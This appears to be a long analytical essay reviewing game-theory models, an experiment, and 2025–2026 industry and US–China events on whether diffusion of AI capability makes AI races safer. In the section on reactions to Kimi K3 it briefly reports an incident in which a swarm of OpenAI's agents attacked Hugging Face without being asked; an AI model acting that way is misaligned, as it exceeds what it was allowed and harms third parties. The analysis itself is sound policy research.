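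Two effects raise the overall risk. First, each state free-rides on the others' safety work and does less of its own, a form of moral hazard that Emery-Xu and colleagues call a public-good effect. Second, the losers tend to be the less capable states, which cut more corners to keep up, and their carelessness now adds to the risk.

Diffusion shrinks the prize largely by letting latecomers have the technology too, which weakens the hopeful argument because latecomers can also cause a disaster with it. When the losers of an AI race end up a few months behind instead of with nothing, the prize is smaller, but there are at least two dangerous systems instead of one.

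The formula for the case in which neither state knows its own capability gives some idea of which effect is larger. Each state's safety level is proportional to

[*γ* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *η*)] / *η*

until it reaches the maximum of 1. If *η* is 0.9 and the loser goes from not mattering at all to mattering as much as the winner, both states cut their safety by 45%. To get back to where they started, *η* would have to fall from 0.9 to about 0.62. So if diffusion shrinks the prize by more than about a third, the race becomes safer on balance, and if it shrinks the prize by less, the race becomes more dangerous.

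That break-even point is probably too favorable to diffusion. The weights always add up to one, so counting danger from the loser's system means counting less from the winner's, when in reality a second dangerous system would add to the total. The formula also leaves out that losers tend to be the more careless side, since neither state knows which side it is.

A related strategic model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, suggests that the second system may go into use only because the laggard catches up with the leader. When the rivals are moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology without catching up.

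### When it pays to wait

Cheap copying can reduce the reward for leading so much that a developer would rather be second. Suppose a leader earns 20 a month more than it would as a follower until its rival copies it, and going first costs 80 more than copying. Leading then pays only if the rival takes more than four months to copy. If the rival takes six months, the leader ends up 40 better off than if it had followed, but if the rival takes three, it ends up 20 worse off. Going first can cost much more than copying, as it probably did for OpenAI's o1 compared with DeepSeek's R1.

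But if every company waits, there is nothing to copy, and the first to go ahead gets a few months of extra revenue. The leader also bears the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe, which gives its rivals another reason to wait.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models that risk. Two firms each have an AI technology that may be unsafe. Each firm can deploy in the first period, which reveals whether its technology is safe, or beta test first and decide in the second period whether to deploy. An unsafe technology harms society, and the firm pays for part of the harm. If a firm deploys early and its technology turns out to be safe, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters later.

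Competition can distort the timing of deployment in two ways. In a race to the bottom, both firms deploy early even though their combined profits would be higher if both waited. With insufficient entry, fewer firms deploy early than would maximise their combined profits.

As an example of the race to the bottom, suppose there is a 20% chance that both firms' technologies are unsafe, that otherwise both are safe, and that beta testing would reveal which. A firm with the whole market earns 1 per period from a safe technology and pays 4.5 for an unsafe one. Deploying early then loses 0.1 on average in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5), so the only reason to do it is to win market share for later. The table gives a firm's total expected profit over both periods.

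| Early firm's later market share | Both wait | Deploys early alone | Both deploy early | Waits while rival deploys | What firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.24 | Both deploy early |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | Each copies what it expects of the other |
| 55% | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 | Both wait |

If the early firm gets a 70% share, the two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. At 60% they face a stag hunt, and Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome a race driven by "fear of missing out". At 55%, a firm waits even if it expects its rival to deploy. This result is the best support for premise 3 in any of these models. It also supports premise 4, because at 60% the two firms need only modest trust to reach the good outcome.

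Diffusion reduces the first-mover advantage, but copying also makes rival technologies more alike, which Choi and colleagues find makes a race to the bottom more likely. If two technologies are probably either both safe or both unsafe, a firm with a safe one will probably face a competitor later, so it benefits more from having taken market share early. If each technology has a 20% chance of being unsafe, the gain from moving early is a quarter larger when the technologies are identical than when they are unrelated. The early firm's extra market share would have to fall by a fifth to offset that increase.

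It's also unclear how much of the first-mover advantage copying removes, because a rival that matches the leader's model still has to win over the leader's customers. Choi and colleagues list several sources of this advantage, including user data, better in-house coding models, and the difficulty of switching once an AI system has learned a customer's habits.

Insufficient entry happens when firms free-ride on a rival's experiment. If the two technologies are nearly identical and beta testing is unreliable, a firm can learn whether its own product is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. One firm may then deploy alone, or neither may deploy, even when joint profits would be highest if both did. This is worse for the firms but may be better for everyone else. When the possible harm to society is large, Choi and colleagues find that society does best if neither firm deploys early, unless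 the second period counts for sufficiently more than the first. It is more worrying when one firm deploys alone, because its rival's decision to wait does not stop it from deploying recklessly.

### Why racers give their models away

Some diffusion is deliberate, and it would be natural to take a developer that gives its model away for one that has stopped racing. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, show that it may be doing this to get ahead. In their model, each team cares only about its own scientific progress minus that of its best rival. A team that opens its model gains from outside contributions, such as bug fixes and extensions, and from a reputation that attracts recruits. Its rivals gain too, because they can study the model and build on it. The team opens its model if it gains more than the best rival does. (The best rival may be a different team afterwards,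 which complicates the comparison.)

For instance, suppose developer A has made 100 units of progress, developer B 95 and developer C 80. If C opens its model, it might gain 5 while A gains 2 and B gains 3. C's distance from the leader would shrink from 20 to 17, so C opens its model. If A opened its model and gained 5, B might learn enough to gain 8. That would cut A's lead from 5 to 2, so A keeps its model closed.

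Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that teams further behind have more reason to open their models, since their secrets are of little use to the leaders. This fits the pattern of Chinese companies releasing open weights while the leading American companies mostly don't. Open releases are also poor evidence for premise 3, because all three teams in the paper's example are racing as hard as ever. The model leaves out safety and the money a company gives up by releasing its product for free, so it can't show whether opening models makes the race more dangerous.

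### Racing out of fear

A party may race mainly because it fears being dominated, and that fear need not shrink when the winner's gain does. In the simple contest, suppose winning would leave a state 10 better off than it is today and losing would leave it 90 worse off. The prize is the difference between the two outcomes, 100, and the state spends 25. If diffusion halves the winner's gain, the prize is still 95 and spending falls only to 23.75. If diffusion halves the loser's loss instead, the prize falls to 55 and spending to 13.75.

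Diffusion can calm a state that is afraid of losing the race only if it protects the loser. It can do that if the state is confident of catching up before the leader can hurt it, which is premise 1 from the lagging state's point of view. A nuclear-armed state may already feel fairly safe, but a state without that protection could reasonably fear even a six-month gap if that were long enough for a crippling cyberattack.

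The atomic bomb is the usual example of a race driven by fear. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later remark that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. They suppose that the United States would have taken fewer risks if its rival had been Britain. Diffusion doesn't change who the rival is. Citing Daniel Ellsberg, they also note that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after the fear had become groundless, when it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

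### The prize that parties believe in

Parties act on the prize they expect, which may not be the real one. Suppose diffusion has cut the true prize from 100 to 50. B has noticed, A still expects a decisive lead worth 100, and each knows what the other thinks. In the simple contest, A now spends 22.2 and B spends 11.1. A spends only slightly less than before, and only because B has cut its spending. If A had noticed too, each would spend 12.5.

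Beliefs about who is ahead can be just as wrong. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built up quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have avoided this race by credibly showing how few missiles it had.

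They draw a similar lesson about hype, which is that a state that overestimates how reliably extra effort leads to winning will cut safety for an advantage it doesn't get. AI developers and governments could easily make this mistake, because they can't see each other's unreleased models and they disagree about what a lead would be worth. Fast diffusion is a reason to relax for someone who agrees with Arbel and Tokson that leads don't last, but a reason to tighten export controls for someone who thinks, like Anthropic, that the United States could lock one in.

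### How equally the winnings must be shared

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. Two rivals decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*, in which case it produces a value *V* and the follower gets a share *S* of it. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, and each side loses *D* regardless of who caused it.

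- Deploying first is worth (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*.
- Following is worth *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being safe and is worth 40 if it is, all of which goes to the side that deploys first. Deployment costs 10, and a catastrophe would do 200 in harm to each side. Deploying first is worth 32 − 40 − 10, or −18, and following is worth −40. Each side would rather deploy than let the other do it, though both would get 0 if neither did. Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change this incentive, because both sides bear the harm whoever deploys. Deploying is then worth −378 and following −400, so the difference is still 22.

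Tan calls the range of values in which parties deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It lies between the value above which deploying first beats following, *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*], and the value above which deploying is worth more than nothing, [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)*π*]. The result depends on each side assuming that the other will deploy. Tan contrasts this with the work of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who model the choice before a race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first.

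Because Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, the suicide region doesn't refute the hopeful argument, which says that diffusion prevents exactly that. More useful here is what happens as the follower's share grows. With the same numbers as before:

| Follower's share | Deploying first beats following above | Deploying beats nothing above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 78.1 |
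| 40% | 62.5 | 104.2 |
| 44.4% | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| 50% | never | 125 |

Splitting the prize equally removes the suicide region completely, but giving the follower 20% only moves the region upwards and makes it slightly wider. At a share of 40%, a system worth 40 no longer falls within the region, but one worth 80 does. The region disappears only once the follower's share reaches 44.4%, and this threshold gets closer to half as the catastrophe gets worse. In the simple contest, by contrast, a 20% share for the loser would already cut effort by 40%. The difference comes from contest sensitivity. In Tan's model, whoever moves first is certain to lead, so any remaining advantage is worth racing for.

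Moderately fast diffusion may therefore not be enough for the hopeful argument to hold in a highly sensitive race. Even if the follower ends up with a fifth of the value, both sides would still rather be the leader and could still deploy too early.

Tan proposes a windfall clause, a treaty that would make the winner share part of its profits. Its advantage over diffusion is that the loser gets money and doesn't need a dangerous system of its own, so the moral hazard that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe would be much weaker. But the loser has to trust the winner to pay, possibly after the winner has become too powerful for anyone to force it to, whereas with diffusion the loser already has its share.

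Even an equal split leaves one motive for racing, the belief that the other side is more dangerous. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and attributes it to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Suppose A thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has 80%, with the winnings split equally and the other numbers as before. A expects −12 from deploying first and −24 from following, so it deploys. If it thought both systems had an 80% chance, it would expect −34 from deploying first and would wait. Spreading the winnings doesn't affect this motive, but spreading safety methods might weaken it if A could see that its rival was using them.

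## Whether rivals race less when they are level

Catch-up can shrink the prize and still make a race more dangerous, because it leaves the leader less time to spend on safety. A developer with a one-year lead can spend six months making its system safe and still finish first, but a developer with a one-month lead can't. The first objection to the hopeful argument rests on this point and disputes premise 3, that parties race less when the prize is smaller.

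### The lead as time for safety

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked what would happen if AI developers published their code and ideas as soon as they could. Most of his argument also applies when AI capability spreads in other ways.

If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so their capabilities are closer. Sharing ideas also reduces the advantage of size. Suppose an advanced system needs three key ideas, and a small team has a 10% chance of finding each one while a large company has a 50% chance. If each has to find all three alone, the company is 125 times as likely to succeed (12.5% against 0.1%). If two of the ideas are already public, it is only five times as likely.

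Some safety work may have to wait until an AI system is nearly finished, because the right way to control the system could depend on its details. In Bostrom's example, this work takes six months after everything else is running. In a close race, a team that stops to do it loses the lead to someone less careful, and perhaps also loses its influence over what happens next. So even a team that would like to stop may decide to continue.

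Safety measures can also make a system perform worse. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept that for a while and use the time to find a better safety method or to get enough international agreement to prevent the launch of unsafe systems. A developer with a short lead would fall behind at once.

The size of the lead limits how much the leader can slow down without being caught. If the leader is six months ahead and its rival continues at full speed, the leader can stop for six months before the rival draws level, or work at half speed for a year. Either choice gives it six extra months. If catch-up halves the lead, it also halves this extra time, whatever happens to the prize for winning.

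However, the budget goes further against a rival that relies on copying. Suppose the follower is four months behind and the leader stops for six. The follower reaches the leader's level after four months by copying what the leader has already done. After that, it has to make its own advances. If this halves its speed, it ends up one month ahead instead of two. The argument is therefore stronger for rivals that can make progress without the leader's help, as the top American companies probably can, than for followers that depend heavily on distillation.

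The argument also assumes that a developer loses a great deal by being overtaken. Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and thought that whoever lost the lead might lose their say over the future. If premise 1 holds and leads aren't decisive, a developer that pauses and gets overtaken loses some revenue and prestige but can catch up a few months later. That loss might still stop a company from pausing, but a government could compensate the company for it.

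### Openness and monopoly

Bostrom also gives reasons to favour openness, and one is very close to the hopeful argument. If developers expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race, they have less reason to put speed before safety and should find it easier to cooperate. A close race also makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise those benefits. This was part of the reason for founding OpenAI, whose co-founder Elon Musk said at the time that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

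Another hope is that many AI systems of similar ability would keep each other in check. Bostrom doubts this, partly because systems built from shared code could all have the same flaw.

The promise to share reduces racing only if developers believe it will last. Bostrom argues that a developer gives up little by being open while advanced AI is far away, since anything published early will have spread by the time it matters. A sensible developer might therefore publish now and become secretive as advanced AI gets close. But if it can do that, its rivals can't count on sharing the benefits. Openness was part of OpenAI's brand when Bostrom wrote, for example, but by 2024 the company was saying little about how it had built o1.

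Developers can shrink the prize for winning without narrowing the gap between them. Bostrom suggests they could own shares in each other. If two companies each own 20% of the other, and the winner ends up worth 100 and the loser nothing, the winner's other shareholders keep 80 and the loser's get 20. Winning is then worth 60 more than losing, instead of 100 more, and the leader still has as much time for safety as before. Bostrom also thinks sharing safety methods is clearly good as long as it doesn't give away much else.

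Bostrom tentatively concludes that a closer race probably increases the risk of human extinction. He adds that someone who mainly cares about people alive today could still reasonably prefer a close race, because getting some share of the benefits matters much more to them than getting a large one. His paper contains no data, and he calls the analysis preliminary.

### Races with several stages

Economists have a more formal reason to expect level rivals to compete hardest. They model research as a race with several stages, in which each firm can see the other's progress. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds that the leader works harder than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage patent race, where both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

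The simple contest from the previous section shows why. Suppose the first party to win two stages gets 100, and each party's chance of winning a stage equals its share of the effort in that stage.

The last stage is the easiest place to start. If A and B have won one stage each, the next stage decides the winner. This is the ordinary contest for 100, in which each spends 25 and makes an average profit of 25.

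Now suppose A has won a stage and B hasn't. If A wins the next stage it gets 100, and if it loses it ends up in the level fight, which is worth 25 to it. A therefore has 75 at stake. B gets nothing if it loses and the same level fight, worth 25, if it wins, so it has only 25 at stake. When the stakes are *a* and *b*, the two parties spend

*a*²*b* / (*a* + *b*)² and *ab*² / (*a* + *b*)²

which comes to 14.1 for A and 4.7 for B.

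| Position | A spends | B spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| A one stage ahead | 14.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| Level with one stage left | 25 | 25 | 50 |

B doesn't try very hard when it is behind, because winning the stage would only lead to an expensive fight, so A can relax a little too. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a later version of the Harris and Vickers model, calls this the discouragement effect. When B draws level, total spending more than doubles, which is roughly what Anthropic fears from a neck-and-neck race with China.

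But this assumes that B had to catch up by its own efforts. If each party instead always gets a free copy of whatever the other achieves in the first stage, winning that stage is worthless, so neither spends anything on it. They are then level when they reach the last stage, and spend 25 each.

Free copying reduces average total spending over the whole race from 64 to 50, but shifts it towards the end. Without copying, the parties spend an average of 31.25 after the first stage, because A often wins straight away, whereas with copying they always spend 50. If the dangerous systems only appear in the last stage, copying increases racing when it is most dangerous, even though it reduces racing overall.

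That result changes if rivals can copy the final achievement too. Copying would have to cut the final prize by 37.5% to bring spending in the last stage back down to 31.25, which it could easily do if followers catch up within months. If Anthropic, Arbel and Tokson are right that there is no finish line, there may be no last stage that rivals can't copy. The hopeful argument holds only if rivals can copy the most powerful systems, which developers have the most reason to keep secret.

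It's unrealistic to expect nobody to work on the first stage, since an inventor keeps a short head start while others copy. Bostrom adds that firms need to do some research to understand everyone else's. They may also do research that anyone can use because it makes something else they sell more valuable, as when a software company gives away a program and charges for support. He still thinks research spending could fall if all monopoly profits disappeared, though easier sharing might speed up progress enough to make up for it.

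How long a lead must be before it makes rivals race less depends partly on luck. In an earlier model, Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects it in the first stage at most. In such a race, a fairly small advantage can decide the outcome. AI doesn't currently look like such a race, since Chinese companies don't seem very discouraged by being months behind.

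These models also measure effort, not danger. A leader that spends more on research could be putting some of that money into safety, and a follower that spends less could be cutting its safety work.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play companies racing each other to develop a technology, and let each player choose how much risk to take. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

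In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Each choice also earned some money immediately, and the table shows how much a player earned in a round.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. The player who had taken the most steps got a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The more often a player had chosen Unsafe, the more likely a setback was. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

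This race has about as much contest sensitivity as a race can have. In a game of nine rounds, which is the expected length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, it wins by half a step and can expect about 99, even in the 90% group. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 6.8 in that group. (In the 10% group they can expect 61.2, slightly more than if both had been safe, so there isn't much of a dilemma.)

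From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer in the 90% group than in the 60% group, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction came true. The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, so the findings they emphasise are exploratory and need to be tested on new data.

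The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest version of the main analysis, the increase was 0.607 in log-odds for a player who had just chosen Safe and whose position in the race was average. That is enough to turn a 50% chance into about 65%. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the increase was only 0.282 and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

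The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe (−0.296 in log-odds, *p* = 0.048). Without controlling for the player's first-round choice, the effect is smaller and no longer significant (−0.238, *p* = 0.113). In simpler models, a larger lead is associated with higher odds of choosing Unsafe. Even in the fullest model, players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

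If the effect is nonetheless real, it gives some support to the hopeful view, because lagging players took more risks and closing the gap should make them more cautious. But by the same estimate, leading players took fewer risks, so closing the gap should make them more reckless by about as much. Catch-up would therefore reduce the overall danger if laggards cause most of it and increase the danger if the leader does.

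Followers slacken in the economic models because they bear the expense of their effort even if they lose. In the experiment they take more risks, because only winners suffer setbacks and so an Unsafe choice doesn't hurt a player who loses. A company that will go bankrupt unless it catches up may be in a similar position to the losing player in the experiment. But a catastrophe caused by AI would also hurt the losers and people outside the race.

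The experiment doesn't include diffusion. A player who was behind couldn't copy the leader, and could catch up only by choosing Unsafe while its rival chose Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing whether laggards can be protected from the temptation to catch up by taking risks. A simple way to protect them would be to let them copy the leader's progress without choosing Unsafe, which would also test premise 3 much more directly.

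The study also simulated a population of players who gradually imitate whichever strategies earn the most. When the maximum risk was 90%, the best strategy was to begin with Safe and then copy the rival's last choice. At 60%, beginning with Unsafe did better. So level rivals can stay safe together in this game, but only if the risk is high enough to make beginning with Safe worthwhile.

### Reactions to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

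Real companies and governments have had two recent scares about Chinese AI catching up, and they reacted differently to each.

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company would bring some releases forward. Trump described R1 as a wake-up call for American industry, and Meta set up war rooms. This fits the objection that level rivals race harder. But R1 also revealed a cheaper way to build reasoning models, which companies would have hurried to use even if a rival hadn't developed it. And releasing a finished model early doesn't necessarily mean the company did less safety work.

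Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap almost completely in July 2026. Two months later, the heads of several American companies were calling for slower development, which is more like what the hopeful argument predicts. But K3 is probably not the reason. Amodei says he was convinced by AI starting to speed up its own development and by the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. British and American tests had also shown by then that K3 was well behind in hacking. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that the West can pace development without losing its dominance because China is too far behind. If that is why the companies felt able to support slower development, their reaction fits Bostrom's argument better than the hopeful one.

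### Anthropic and the value of a lead

Anthropic has come close to writing Bostrom's argument into company policy. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards weren't adequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

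Under a rule like this, a company will stop in fewer situations as rivals catch up. The best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were almost level that spring, so the condition for pausing would have been hard to meet. This is probably the best real example of the first objection, but there are other explanations. A company might conclude that pausing alone is pointless if others will build the same thing anyway, which can be true whatever the gap between them. It might also want to get out of an expensive promise.

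Seven months later, Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to make their systems safer. An American lead of four to eight months is too short for a delay of that length, so either China has to slow down too or the lead has to grow.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants a slowdown but insists that it must not let China overtake. He supports limits on chip exports, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, all of which would slow diffusion. In his view, slow diffusion to China makes it possible for American companies to pace themselves.

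Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), gives another reason to want a lead, which is that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. He says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. But he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Using a lead to gain influence in this way may therefore leave everyone else with less time.

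A less flattering explanation for his call to slow down is that Anthropic might want to keep its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This can't be the whole explanation, because Altman, whose company is losing to Anthropic by Karpf's account, agreed with the proposal. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto.

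The agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic is fairly good evidence for the hopeful view that rivals race less when they are level, since the two are close rivals and both accepted outside evaluators. But evaluators burden a company much less than a limit on its speed would. Amodei also says that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and need government support, and a limit is easier to endorse when it can't take effect yet.

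### China's view of an American lead

A lead that gives one side time can look like a threat to the other. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He also questions how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, which is the conversion-time problem again.

The response from China has not been encouraging. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, describing the pacing proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after being called a "grave danger". He would rather talk about what both sides stand to lose, as in the arms talks of the Cold War.

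The terms of an agreement probably matter more than its wording. If the United States and China slow down equally, the one that is behind stays behind. It might accept that if it felt safe in second place, but a country that fears domination has good reason to refuse. This complicates Anthropic's view that talks with China will go best when the American lead is large. A large lead gives the United States more room to make concessions, but it also gives China more reason to want to catch up before signing anything.

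### Trump and the dialogue with China

Trump rejected the call to slow down. Kumari reports that he stressed the importance of the United States staying ahead of China, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This fits the first objection if he is worried about how close China is. But someone who believes that the winner takes everything would want to race at almost any distance. If that is his view, premise 2 fails, because diffusion hasn't changed his mind about the size of the prize. He may also just dislike regulating American companies.

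His government did accept some restraint at the end of September, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading technology companies. According to Amodei, it recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

A few days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. Amodei praised the channel but still called for strict export controls.

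The dialogue fits the hopeful argument, since it followed a summer in which China had seemed to catch up. It also fits Anthropic's, because the United States was still ahead. The attack on Hugging Face may have mattered more than China's progress or the American lead, and the two presidents also had trade to discuss. A hotline is a weak test of either argument, because telling a rival about an accident hardly slows anyone down. A joint limit on training would be a much better test, because China would have to accept staying behind or the United States would have to give up some of its lead.

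## What more developers do to speed and risk

If six companies join a race between two, the original two may hurry more because they have more rivals. Eight companies would then be able to cause a disaster, instead of two. These effects don't always occur together, since in some models each developer becomes more careful as others join, but the total risk still rises.

Without an agreement, each developer does what is best for itself. Several models of the resulting race give different results on whether more developers make it more dangerous. Much of the difference depends on whether a disaster can come only from the winner, from the most reckless developer, or from each developer separately.

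### When only the winner can cause a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first AI. The set-up is the same as in the two-state race that Emery-Xu and colleagues later studied. Each team's capability is drawn at random from between 0 and *µ*. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins, and only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster. Enmity, written *e* here, is again what a team loses if another team builds a working AI first.

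The number *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If *µ* is 1, the least capable team possible could match the most capable one by dropping all its precautions. If *µ* is 6, dropping them would make up only a sixth of the difference.

With *n* teams, the safety levels are as follows, up to a maximum of 1.

- If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, every team chooses *µ* / *en*.
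- If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*.

In the first case, extra teams reduce safety because each team risks less by being careless. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

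In the third case, extra teams narrow the lead even though nobody copies anything, because they make it more likely that someone is close behind the leader. The average lead is *µ* / (*n* + 1), which is a third of *µ* with two teams and a sixth with five.

The table applies these formulas to an enmity of 0.5 and shows the chance of disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 6 | Five teams, *µ* = 6 |
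|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Five teams are safer than two only when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that situation only weak teams take risks, and the winner among five teams is unlikely to be weak. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two when *µ* reaches about 3.8, where the risk is only about 5% anyway.

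Today's AI race is probably closest to the bottom row, because public tests show roughly who is ahead. Those tests do miss unreleased models. Diffusion may also lower *µ* by making developers' capabilities more similar, and a lower *µ* never makes any of these races safer.

On the other hand, diffusion might reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust, along with joint projects and common aims. When teams know nothing about capabilities, only the product of enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*) matters, so halving the enmity makes up for doubling the number of teams. But Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They would split teams up only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams could somehow forget how capable the others were.

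The model assumes that the race ends with the first AI, so it leaves out the danger from the losers' systems.

### When the most reckless developer sets the risk

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes that every player ends up with a working product. Each chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown level it causes a catastrophe that hits everyone. This level is the same for all players, so the risk depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

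A player that loosens its restrictions slightly more than the others gains a better chance of winning. The gain is proportional to

(*N* − 1) / *N*²

where *N* is the number of players. This is 0.25 with two players, 0.19 with four and 0.11 with eight, because a small advantage is less likely to be enough to beat a larger field. The main cost doesn't shrink in the same way, since a player that dies in a catastrophe is no better off because more others die with it. A player with no rivals would have no contest to win and would be safer still. So two is the worst possible number.

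The result holds only if no player values winning too highly. Polborn gives the example of a prize of 0.1, at which a player would accept one extra percentage point of catastrophe risk for ten extra percentage points in the chance of winning. (The physicist Arthur Compton's first reaction to the risk that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere corresponds to a prize of 0, because he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending mankind.) With a prize of 0.1, the formula gives these chances of catastrophe.

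| Players | Low contest sensitivity (3) | High contest sensitivity (30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 35% |
| 8 | 3.1% | 24% |

These figures assume that the players settle on the safest outcome in which none of them would gain by changing course alone. It is also stable for every player to be as reckless as possible, because a player that is careful alone lowers its own odds of winning without making anyone safer.

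Newcomers could also be more reckless than the players already in the race. In this model, everyone ends up with the same restrictions, and the player that values winning most determines how loose they are. With three players, a prize of 0.1 and low sensitivity, the risk is 6.1%. If a fourth player joins who values winning twice as much, the formula gives 9.7%. Entry therefore makes the race safer only if newcomers don't value winning much more than the existing players do.

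A bigger problem is the assumption that eight systems are no more dangerous than one with the same restrictions. That would be reasonable if the danger came from a flaw in a method they all use, and copying makes shared flaws more likely because it makes technologies more alike. But the assumption doesn't fit accidents that depend on how careful a particular company is. If eight companies each have an independent 10% chance of such an accident, each would have to cut its risk to about 2.6% to bring the chance of at least one accident down to what it would be with two companies at 10%.

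### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

A year later Polborn and two colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from different assumptions in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, but has less left for safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

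They also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the risk becomes so high that the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway.

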